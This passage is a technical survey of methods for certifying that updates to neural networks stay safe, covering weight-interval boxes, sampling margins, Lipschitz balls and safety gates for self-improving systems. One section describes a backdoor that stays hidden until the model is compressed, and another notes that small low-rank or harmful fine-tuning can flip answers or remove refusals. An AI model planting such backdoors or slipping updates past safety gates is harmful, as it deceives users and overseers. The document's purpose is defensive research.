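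*In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines a language model's updates to a region of weights that provably leaves its released 4-bit file unchanged. The motivation is that test reports and safety reviews refer to a specific file, and an ordinary update makes them out of date. But this guarantee does not limit what the model does after it has learned something new.

### Intervals for the weights

Regions of arbitrary shape are too hard to compute with, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box, in which each parameter has its own lower and upper limit. (Another option is a ball around the current weights, with a radius derived from a Lipschitz constant.) Interval bound propagation works much as before, except that the weights are intervals too. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.

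For example, give the two-neuron network the input (1, 0) and let each of its six weights move up or down by at most r, where r is less than 1. Both hidden neurons then lie in [1 − r, 1 + r]. In the last layer,

y ≥ (1 − r)² − (1 + r)² = −4r.

This proves y ≥ −0.5 for any r up to 0.125. In this network, (1, 0) also happens to be the worst input for the whole box, so the box is safe over the entire domain.

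The box is stricter than necessary for many individual updates. It limits the weight on h1 in the last line to 1.125, although that weight could rise to 1.5 if the other five stayed fixed. A box has to divide the network's margin among the weights before anyone knows which of them will need to change for the next task.

Real implementations lose a little more precision for speed. They store each interval as a centre and a radius, which lets them multiply whole matrices with about four times the computation of running the network normally. Multiplying [0.5, 1.5] by [0, 1] this way gives [−0.5, 1.5], while the exact answer is [0, 1.5]. The result is still sound because it contains every possible product.

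Clipping projects an update into a box by moving any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. This is simple and requires no data. Checking whether a network lies inside the box is just as easy, so the publisher of a model could certify a box once and later check a customer's fine-tuned version without knowing how the customer trained it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest this use and point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that permit planned updates to medical software if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

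When the network learns several tasks in turn, the developer computes a box for each one and keeps only the overlap. The overlap can shrink with each task but never grow, so it may eventually become too small for the network to learn anything new. If the developer keeps some examples from the old tasks, they can compute a new box around the current weights within which all the old requirements hold.

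### Searching for a large box

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine its size and the safety requirement in one formula:

L = size of box + λ·(δ − average upper bound on φ)

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement. The search, called a primal-dual search, alternates between adjusting the limits of the box to increase L and updating λ. It raises λ if the bound on φ exceeds δ and lowers it if the bound is below δ. The box grows when λ is small and shrinks back towards meeting the requirement when λ is large.

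The search follows gradients, so it needs a smooth function. Accuracy is not smooth because it jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong, so the search uses the probability that the network gives to the correct answer instead. Once the search finishes, a separate calculation finds a lower bound on the true accuracy across the box. A poor search can produce a box that is small or that fails this check, but it cannot cause a box whose bound is too low to pass.

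A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early on. The search seemed to widen the box mostly along weights that barely affected the output, and hardly at all along the weights that mattered for the next task. The method therefore saves boxes along the way, certifies each one, and projects each update into whichever box is nearest or gives the best results on the new data.

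They also tried guessing which weights the next task would need. In a test with handwritten digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task with an ordinary box. Freezing 82.5% of the weights, chosen using some examples from the second task, raised this to 73%. Without such examples, the best result was 39%. These are averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong, but the network may then hardly be able to learn the next task.

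### The sampling trap

Nobody can compute the expected φ over every photograph or comment that a network might receive, so the certificate uses an average over a finite sample. If the sample is small, that average can be far from the expected value.

Suppose the certificate for the two-neuron network relies on only two inputs, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). x1 is not greater than x2 in either input, so h1 is 0 and its weight has no effect. The output is 1 at both points for every value of a, so the largest region that passes is the entire number line. But at a = 1, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, which violates the specification.

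Searching for the largest region makes the problem worse. The search expands the region wherever the sample doesn't constrain it, including in directions that affect the network's behavior on inputs outside the sample.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and the sample has N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − β the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

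√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, this margin is about 0.019. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% then requires a worst-case error rate on the sample of no more than about 8.1%. With 1,000 examples the margin grows to 0.059. With two examples it is 1.3, which exceeds the largest possible error rate, so the correction would rightly have prevented any guarantee based on the two points above.

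The examples must be independent draws from the distribution the guarantee covers, so the developer can't add hard cases to the sample. The score must also have known limits. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, has no upper limit, so the developer would have to cap it.

### Using the same sample twice

Hoeffding's inequality works well for a box that the developer fixed before drawing the sample. For each example, interval bound propagation gives one upper bound on φ over the whole box. These bounds are independent, so a single correction applies to their average. Each bound covers every parameter setting in the box, so the guarantee does too. It remains valid for later updates within the box, even if the developer trains on the certification sample.

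The argument fails if the search used the sample to choose the box. For example, a text classifier might have one weight per word, and nearly every new text might contain some rare word that is missing from the sample of 10,000 texts. The search could then let the weights of all the missing words take any value without changing any result on the sample. A classifier updated within that box could misclassify nearly all new text, even with a margin of 0.019.

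The standard solution is to split the data, using one part to find the box and the other to certify it. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) does this for a related problem, specifying its candidates with development data and choosing which bounds to compute before examining the calibration data. One can also use the certification sample to choose the best of m boxes, if the boxes are fixed beforehand and ln(1/β) in the formula is replaced with ln(m/β). This increases the margin slightly, from 0.019 to 0.024 for 100 boxes and 10,000 examples. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes a similar logarithmic term for choosing among m settings.

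The problem recurs if the developer trains the network further on the old test examples and then computes a new box around it, because those examples are no longer a fair test of the new box. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) makes this point about its own risk certificates, and its remedy is a fresh batch of data at every step.

It isn't clear that the experiments in *Provably Safe Model Updates* meet these conditions. The main text requires examples held out during training, but the algorithm in the appendix trains the network on a data set and then computes the box from the same data. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the certificates are valid for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't extend them to new ones. The difference may be small when the box covers only a few weights and the data set is large, but the paper doesn't bound it.

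### Results for image and text classifiers

The image experiments divide ten categories into five pairs and train a network on one pair after another. This usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses its ability to classify the earlier pairs. The comparisons include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that discourages forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but offers no guarantee against it.

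The first data set was Split-MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into pairs, and the network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair each digit belongs to, and every continual-learning method did well. In the hardest, it must choose among all the digits seen so far. There the certified method was competitive with the uncertified ones and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy as long as later training stayed inside the box. Storing 15,000 old examples improved its results considerably. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

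For Split-CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the researchers trained the whole ResNet18 network on the first pair of categories. They then updated only the final classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the rest of the network. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles and the kinds of animal and vehicle changed over time, the certified method was more accurate than the competing methods. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the competing methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case bound. Choosing among all ten categories remained extremely difficult for every method.

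The text experiments used language models from five companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, to turn each comment into a list of numbers. A single linear layer classified the comment as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one set of comments, certified a box for its accuracy, and updated it on five other sets. They did the same with a classifier that labels text as negative, neutral or positive, training it on English and updating it on other languages. The certificates guaranteed that the classifiers would keep a substantial part of their original accuracy, often with only a small loss on the new task. In some cases, they matched or beat a classifier updated with EWC on the new task.

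These experiments left the language models unchanged. The guarantee covers a single layer that reads their output, so it does not apply to fine-tuning a language model or to the text the model would write. It also covers only average accuracy on labelled comments, which is much narrower than harm.

A single linear layer is also the best case for interval bounds. For one example, each weight enters the calculation only once, so the bounds on the scores are exact apart from rounding. The remaining looseness comes from averaging over examples, because the certificate finds the worst weights for each example separately, and there may be no single setting of the weights that is bad for all of them.

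### Why early layers freeze

Interval bounds get looser with every layer because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons turns the values s and t into s + t and s − t. Applying it twice gives 2s and 2t, so if s and t can each vary by r, the true results vary by 2r. Interval arithmetic doubles the radius at each layer and gives 4r. The bound is twice as wide as it should be after two layers and 1,024 times as wide after twenty.

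In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied this effect for intervals on the inputs. They define tightness as the true width of the output range divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives. For freshly initialised networks without ReLUs, they proved that tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. Training a network specifically for interval bounds makes them much tighter but makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

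When the weights are given as intervals, uncertainty about an early weight likewise grows as it passes through the later layers, while uncertainty about a final-layer weight affects the output directly. A search for the largest possible box will therefore allow the widest intervals in the later layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks can end up effectively frozen. Their method can in principle handle a network of any size, but for a large one the certified box might allow changes only in layers near the output.

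Tighter bounds would help. Wicker and colleagues derived linear bounds for networks with interval weights, and found that these usually gave better guarantees than plain intervals but required more computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN, a linear bounding method for inputs, to interval weights. CROWN uses the sign of each weight to decide whether to carry forward an upper or a lower bound, so its usual rule doesn't work when a weight's interval includes zero and the sign is unknown.

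### InterContiNet

The main predecessor of this method is InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues built to prevent catastrophic forgetting and described in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022). For each task, InterContiNet first trains the centre of the box in the usual way, keeping it inside the previous box. It then shrinks the intervals from the widest that fit until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead seek the largest box that meets the requirement.

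InterContiNet's guaranteed accuracy can be far below its actual accuracy. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the fraction set to 95%, InterContiNet guaranteed that this accuracy would never fall below about 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, it guaranteed only about 5%, yet actual accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. A higher guarantee gives a smaller box, so the network learns later tasks less well.

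On the version of Split-MNIST where the network must choose among all ten digits, InterContiNet averaged 41% accuracy, compared with 19% for EWC and 49% for the best uncertified method. On Split-CIFAR10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 10%, so the guarantee there was very weak. Even when the network was given the pair of classes each image came from, InterContiNet reached 73%, compared with 93% for the best uncertified method. All its guarantees apply to the training examples, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge.

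The method was also hard to tune. The learning rate for the widths of the intervals ranged from 1,000 in one experiment to 10⁻²⁰ in another, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take as a sign of numerical instability. In their comparison, InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, and computing them took 52 seconds, four times as long as the newer method took.

### SafeAdapt

Accuracy is an average, but some requirements must hold every time. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state. They call the certified region a Rashomon set.

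SafeAdapt assumes that someone can label every unsafe action. An action in a given state is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The specification requires the agent's preferred action in every safety-critical state to be safe.

SafeAdapt can list and check every safety-critical state because the number of states is finite. It therefore doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality to generalize from a sample. The guarantee covers the worst case, provided SafeAdapt's assumptions hold.

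The preferred action can change abruptly, so SafeAdapt works with a smoother quantity, the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has n safe actions and their total probability is more than n/(n + 1). At least one of them then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(n + 1), so the preferred action is safe. With three safe actions, a total above 75% is enough.

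Raising the total probability of the safe actions doesn't help unless the total passes this threshold. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15% and an unsafe one has 40%, so the agent prefers a safe action. Changing these to 38%, 23% and 39% raises the safe total from 60% to 61%, but the agent now prefers the unsafe action.

SafeAdapt finds a box of weights in which the total stays above the threshold in every safety-critical state. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, with the weights clipped to the box after each step. The guarantee requires that the original agent already passes the threshold, that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action, and that the agent always takes its preferred action instead of choosing at random.

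Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges them. The table compares SafeAdapt with EWC and unrestricted training. The first two columns of results show safety on the old task after training on the new one.

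| Game | Training method | Critical states handled safely | Runs with no unsafe action | Average reward on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
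| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

The guarantee did not reduce performance on the new task on the 4×4 lake, but on the 8×8 lake SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than the other methods. EWC might have done better with different settings, since the experiments used only one penalty strength. But no penalty strength would have given EWC a guarantee, because a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh any fixed penalty.

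An agent can stay safe on the old task and still get worse at it. In Poisoned Apple, the SafeAdapt agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, although the agent never took a poisoned apple. The certificate also doesn't cover the new task. It proves that the agent would still avoid the holes in the old lake if it returned there, but not that it avoids the holes in the new one. To certify safety on the new task, someone would have to label the unsafe actions on the new map, and the network would have to be safe there before the search for a box could begin.

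SafeAdapt depends on a complete list of safety-critical states and a correct label for every action in them. A short program can produce both for a grid with a few dozen squares. Most robots have continuous states and actions, which Anisimov and colleagues leave to future work.

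## Guarantees from the size of the weight change

A certified box requires a search for a lower and an upper limit on every weight. A cruder certificate needs only the network's margin and the fastest rate at which its output can change as its weights change. Any update shorter than the margin divided by that rate is safe. Measuring an update's length takes almost no time, so a developer could do it after every training step. The hard part is finding a value for this rate that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

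### Margin divided by sensitivity

Let θ be the current parameters and θ′ the updated ones. The length of the update, ‖θ′ − θ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that for every input in the domain

|y(θ′) − y(θ)| ≤ L·‖θ′ − θ‖.

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the output with respect to the parameters. If the old network meets its specification with margin m, an update shorter than m/L moves the output by less than m, so the updated network still meets the specification. The weights reachable by such updates form a ball of radius m/L around the current weights.

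If only the weight on h1 in the last line of the two-neuron network changes, by an amount a, the output changes by a·h1. Since h1 never exceeds 1, L = 1, and the margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5. This radius is exact for increases but too strict for decreases, which never break the specification. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so its radius can be no larger than the most restrictive direction allows.

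The constant L also depends on which weights may change. If the weight on h2 can change as well, L rises to 2 and the radius falls to 0.25, the same limit that Ugare and colleagues' condition gave for reusing an old proof.

The constant must hold throughout the ball, not only at its centre. It is easy to use the slope at the current weights by mistake, because that is much easier to compute. Suppose the network is y = w1·w2·x, with both weights equal to 1, x between 0 and 1, and the specification y ≤ 1.5. The margin is 0.5 and the slope at the current weights is √2, so dividing the margin by the slope gives a radius of 0.354. But raising both weights to 1.24 is a change of length 0.339, which is within that radius, and it violates the specification by giving y = 1.54 at x = 1. The slope increases as the weights grow, and reaches √2 + r at the edge of a ball of radius r. Using that larger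 value as the constant gives a sound radius of 0.293.

Researchers have long used the same argument for changes to the input. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, which uses a classifier's margin and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input to calculate how far an image can change with its label guaranteed to stay the same.

### The smallest change that flips an answer

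Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a version of the margin bound for classifiers. Let γ be the lead of the correct label's score over its closest rival on one input, and let Δθ be the update. Any update that changes the answer on that input must satisfy

γ ≤ 2^((p−1)/p)·L·‖Δθ‖ₚ.

Here p selects how length is measured, and p = 2 gives ordinary length. The factor in front is needed because an update can lower the correct answer's score and raise the rival's at the same time. For p = 2, a change of length 1 can lower one score by about 0.71 and raise the other by the same amount, which shrinks the lead by √2.

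Suppose an update changes only the final layer, and the vector z that enters this layer has length 10. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of z, so L = 10. If the lead is 2, flipping the answer requires a weight change of length at least 2/(√2 × 10), or about 0.141.

No smaller limit would be correct here, because a change of that length can erase the lead. Evans and Tanner give a formula for the smallest change to one weight matrix that produces a chosen change d in the scores. For a single input and the final layer, this change is d·zᵀ/‖z‖², and its length is the length of d divided by the length of z. If the correct score falls by 1 and the rival's rises by 1, d has length √2, so the smallest change again has length 0.141.

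For an earlier layer, the formula works backwards from the desired scores to the change needed in that layer's output. This requires the later layers to be reversible near their current values, which ReLU often prevents. Evans and Tanner therefore tested the formula on a five-layer network with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. They trained one layer at a time to flip an answer while penalising large changes. The smallest successful change to the fourth layer had length 0.110, compared with 0.104 from the formula, and no successful change to any layer was shorter than the formula's value for that layer. However, the formula gives the smallest change that reaches one chosen set of scores. For the earlier layers, a different set of scores might also give the wrong answer and require a smaller change.

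Evans and Tanner also prove that allowing changes in more layers never increases the minimum total length. A limit calculated for one layer may therefore be too generous for an update that changes the whole network. The formula has another uncomfortable implication: flipping the answer on a single input takes only a rank-one change to a matrix, the simplest kind that LoRA can make. (LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to existing weight matrices.)

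### Compression that activates a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Evans and Tanner trained networks whose backdoor also stayed inactive until someone compressed the network. A customer who tested the original network with the trigger would find little or nothing wrong, and would then activate the backdoor by compressing the network, a routine step that people generally assume is harmless.

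In one image classifier with ten labels, 10% of images carrying the trigger received the attacker's chosen label before compression, the rate expected by chance. After a slight low-rank compression of the final layer, 96% did. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%. The attack also worked on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, but the backdoor was already partly active before compression, and compression noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

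The margin bound can show that a given amount of compression is too small to activate the backdoor on a particular input. Evans and Tanner tested this with pruning on one image, where the correct label led by 2.55. With 10% of the weights removed, the bound showed that this lead could shrink by at most 1.61, so the answer could not change. At 11% the limit was 5.40, which no longer ruled out a change. The answer changed at 17%, when the limit had reached 73.

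The bound was conservative in this test, but the test isn't a proof. Evans and Tanner estimated the constant, about 564, from the slope at particular weights, the same shortcut that gave an unsafe radius for y = w1·w2·x. They say the threshold holds for the estimated constant, and it applies only to this image.

### Why proved constants are so large

A proved bound on the effect of a weight change has to allow for the most that every later layer could amplify it. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the change in the gap between two output scores when each weight in one layer moves by at most ε. For the final layer, the limit is 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. For an earlier layer, the limit also includes a product of the norms of the layers that follow, so it can grow exponentially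 with depth.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) includes a proved bound that can be computed by hand. It applies to ReLU networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose parameters lie between −1 and 1 before and after the update. The output changes by at most the largest change in any parameter, times the number of weight layers, times the product of (width + 1) over the input and hidden layers. For the two-neuron network, the multiplier is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, so a margin of 0.5 lets each weight move by about 0.028, compared with 0.125 under interval arithmetic. For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the multiplier exceeds 10³⁴.

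Computing the smallest valid constant is intractable in general, so researchers usually multiply or add bounds for the separate layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the combined bound small by restricting the weights throughout training. Their transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, while an ordinary transformer predicted 39.4%. Matching that accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

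That bound concerns changes to the input, but the same problem applies to weight changes. Changing an early layer's weights alters the input to every later layer, so the effect depends on how sensitive those layers are to their inputs. The true sensitivity may be far lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160. Nobody has a proof that turns such observations into a small constant, and a margin divided by 10²⁶⁴ is too small to allow any update.

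### Accepting updates indefinitely

Some systems may go on updating themselves for a long time, so even a small risk at each update could add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. A safety oracle determines whether the update is really safe, but it is too slow to use every time. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

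- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting safe updates.

A gate that rejects everything meets the condition on risk and fails the one on usefulness. A gate that accepts everything does the reverse.

Scrivens proves that no classifier can meet both conditions under certain assumptions. The argument starts from a standard inequality,

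TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If safe and unsafe updates look alike to the gate, it can reject more of the unsafe ones only by rejecting more of the safe ones too. Suppose δₙ = 1/n² and β = 2/3. Then TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms have a finite sum, so the expected number of safe updates that the gate ever accepts is finite.

The theorem assumes that any set of updates with some chance of containing a safe one also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. It also assumes that no update is too much more likely under the safe distribution than under the unsafe one, and that δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens points out that the theorem can fail for slower schedules such as 1/(n·ln² n), and that it may not apply to discrete parameters.

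Scrivens calculates how much a classifier can achieve over a limited number of steps. Suppose the safe and unsafe updates follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ may add up to at most 1 over a million steps. The TPRₙ can then add up to at most 87.

Scrivens instead proposes a "ball verifier", which accepts an update exactly when it is shorter than m/L. If L is correct, the verifier never accepts an unsafe update. Scrivens concludes that gates should verify updates instead of classifying them.

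The theorem limits only gates that cannot identify any region free of unsafe updates. That may well describe most learned classifiers, but the theorem doesn't limit classification as such. The ball test is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters, and the theorem covers every such rule, however it was derived. The ball verifier escapes the limit only because the ball contains safe updates and no unsafe ones, so the overlap assumption is false for the updates it judges. A classifier that learned to measure the length of an update could escape in the same way.

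### How little fits inside the ball

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the idea on small networks that steer a simulated robot around three obstacles. The margin is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle on a fixed list of routes, so the guarantee covers only those routes. The table shows the radius for four network sizes, calculated first with a constant derived mathematically and then with one estimated from sampled updates.

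| Parameters | Margin | Constant from analysis | Radius from analysis | Radius from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 53.6 | 0.0090 | 0.0629 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 141 | 0.0021 | 0.0262 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 1,849 | 0.00017 | 0.0346 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 6,533 | 0.00003 | 0.0238 |

The radius from analysis fell about 300-fold, mostly because the constant grew. A change of length 0.00003 spread evenly over 17,408 parameters moves each one by about 0.0000002, far less than rounding a weight of ordinary size to 16 bits does. The radius from sampling fell by less than two thirds. The two radii differed by a factor of 7 for the smallest network and about 770 for the largest, so either the analysis became extremely loose or sampling increasingly missed the dangerous directions.

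Scrivens calls the constants from analysis provable. They come from equations for how sensitive the robot's path is to each parameter, but the paper doesn't show that this sensitivity stays within the constant across the whole ball. A more general method, Grönwall's inequality, gave a constant of 3,227 for the network with 240 parameters.

Small balls also make the comparison with classifiers misleading. All 18 classifier configurations that Scrivens tested on the 240-parameter network either accepted many unsafe updates or rejected nearly everything. The ball verifier accepted all 500 updates it was given, and all were safe, but these updates were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. A gate that accepted everything would have got the same result. On updates as large as those given to the classifiers, the ball verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

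The ball can be larger if the update can change only some of the parameters. In one network, the radius was 37 times larger when the update could change only the parameters that set how quickly each neuron responds.

### Moving the ball

A system that stays inside one small ball can hardly improve. Scrivens therefore chains balls together. When the system has gone as far as it can within one ball, the oracle checks the new parameters, and the verifier computes a new margin, a new constant and a new ball around them. The total change can then be much larger than any one radius. On a simulated robot arm, a chain of ten balls let the network move about 17 times as far as the first radius, and its reward improved from about −12 to about −9. The safety margin also grew on that task.

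On the obstacle course, ten balls improved performance by about 10% while the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. When Scrivens added obstacles to the robot arm's workspace, the reward rose from −11.8 to −9.8 over six balls and then stopped rising. Over the next four balls, the margin shrank from 0.007 to 0.001.

Infinitely many accepted updates can therefore add up to only a small change. In the two-neuron network, suppose each update raises the weight on h1 by half of the remaining margin. The weight goes from 1 to 1.25, then 1.375, then 1.4375, and so on. Every update is safe and the gate accepts all of them, which meets both of Scrivens's conditions, but the weight never reaches 1.5.

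In the experiment with obstacles around the robot arm, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe updates out of 400 checks, where a sound verifier would have accepted none. These chains used constants estimated from samples and multiplied by 2.5 for safety, and in that run the estimate was evidently too low.

### The language-model experiments

For language models, Scrivens relies on estimated constants throughout and calls the resulting guarantee conditional. In the smaller experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, using 147,456 LoRA parameters. Scrivens defined "safe" by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, and any score below 32.6 counted as safe, which left a margin of 16.31. Scrivens estimated the constant by changing the weights in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five,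 which gave 0.168.

The margin divided by this constant is about 97, but the paper reports a radius of 2.53 because Scrivens capped it at half the length of the LoRA parameter vector. All 50 random updates inside this radius were safe, but 8 of 100 updates outside it were unsafe. The estimated constant implies that every update shorter than 97 is safe, so these 8 contradict it unless they were all more than 38 times as long as the reported radius.

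Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the worst case. A random direction in d dimensions usually has only about 1/√d of its length along any particular direction, which is 1/384 for 147,456 parameters. If perplexity rose steadily along a single dangerous direction, the steepest of 100 random probes would typically show less than 1% of the true slope. Multiplying that estimate by five would still give less than 4% of the true slope.

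In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, in random directions and in the most damaging direction they could find. Random changes up to a certain size left test scores the same, but even the smallest change they tried in the most damaging direction destroyed the abilities they measured. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so its changes aren't random. In their experiments, fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data still behaved much like a random change, while fine-tuning on harmful data quickly removed the model's refusals.

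Scrivens also derives a formula for a transformer's constants, which would avoid the need for sampling. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the constants of all later layers. But the radii in the paper, such as 0.00018 for GPT-2, match 0.3 divided by the product of the number of layers and the layer's own constant, so they seem to leave out the later layers' constants. If each later layer only doubled a change, the radius for the first of GPT-2's 12 layers would need to be about 2,000 times smaller.

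The larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps with about 1.26 million LoRA parameters. Each ball had a radius of 0.011, and 158 of the steps stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 required a call to the oracle and a new ball. The oracle consisted of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. By the end, the model had moved 234 times the radius of a ball.

Scrivens then repeated the run with an oracle of 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. This oracle rejected the model in 20 of 49 calls, finding violations that the ten-prompt check had missed, and classified the final model as unsafe. The ball still covered about three quarters of the steps, which shows that it saves oracle calls. Scrivens also takes this as evidence that the method works with any oracle, but a sound gate that started from a safe model would not have ended with one that its own oracle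 classified as unsafe.

The margin may be part of the explanation. Scrivens used a margin of 1.0, which appears to be the share of prompts the model handled safely. In the stricter test, a score of 0.98 counted as unsafe, so a perfect score was at most 0.02 away from failure. With a margin of 0.02, the radius would be 50 times smaller. A share of prompts also jumps when a single answer changes, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The method would need a smoother measure of safety.

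Chaining therefore depends on the oracle being right at every new ball, because each ball extends the oracle's verdict to nearby parameters. If the oracle wrongly approves a model, the next ball is centred on an unsafe model. Deciding what the oracle should test is a specification problem.

### Proving the size of an update without revealing it

A company that fine-tunes a model may want to keep its weights secret, in which case nobody outside can measure the update. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, address this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The original developer and the company that fine-tunes the model each publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The company then proves to an auditor that the difference between the two sets of weights meets a stated limit.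 There is a separate method for each of three limits:

- Small: the company multiplies the update by random vectors of +1s and −1s and proves that every result is below a threshold. A long update tends to give large results.
- Low-rank: a matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple products. The company commits to these products, and the auditor checks at a random point that they add up to the update. A false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.
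- Sparse: the company commits to a list of changed weights, and random weighted sums test whether anything outside the list has changed.

Shang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA.

| Part of the model | Limit | Matrices or blocks | Size of proof | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rank at most 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| Feedforward | Length at most 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
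| Embedding | At most 200 changed weights | 1 | 30 KB | 12 seconds |

The whole proof is 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the update, and an auditor can check it in about 10 milliseconds. When Shang and colleagues lowered the rank limit to 4, the check rejected every attention matrix. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a real system's running times could differ.

The check on length looks weaker than the paper reports. With its 40 random vectors and stated error rate, the formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted length. An update 1.5 times as long as permitted should then pass nearly nine times out of ten, and the check would become reliable only for updates nearly three times the permitted length. Yet Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted length. The proof that the check is sound has a related gap,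 because it argues that the results will often be large from an inequality that gives only an upper bound on how often they are. A lower threshold or a different statistic could probably fix this, and the methods for low-rank and sparse updates don't depend on the check.

Even a perfect check of this kind certifies only the change in the weights, not the change in behaviour, as Shang and colleagues say. In the two-neuron network, raising the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.6 is a rank-one change to a single weight, but it breaks the specification. A limit on rank or on the number of changed weights doesn't limit the size of the change, and Evans and Tanner's formula shows that a rank-one change can flip any one answer. Such limits can still help enforce an agreement about how a company may modify a model.

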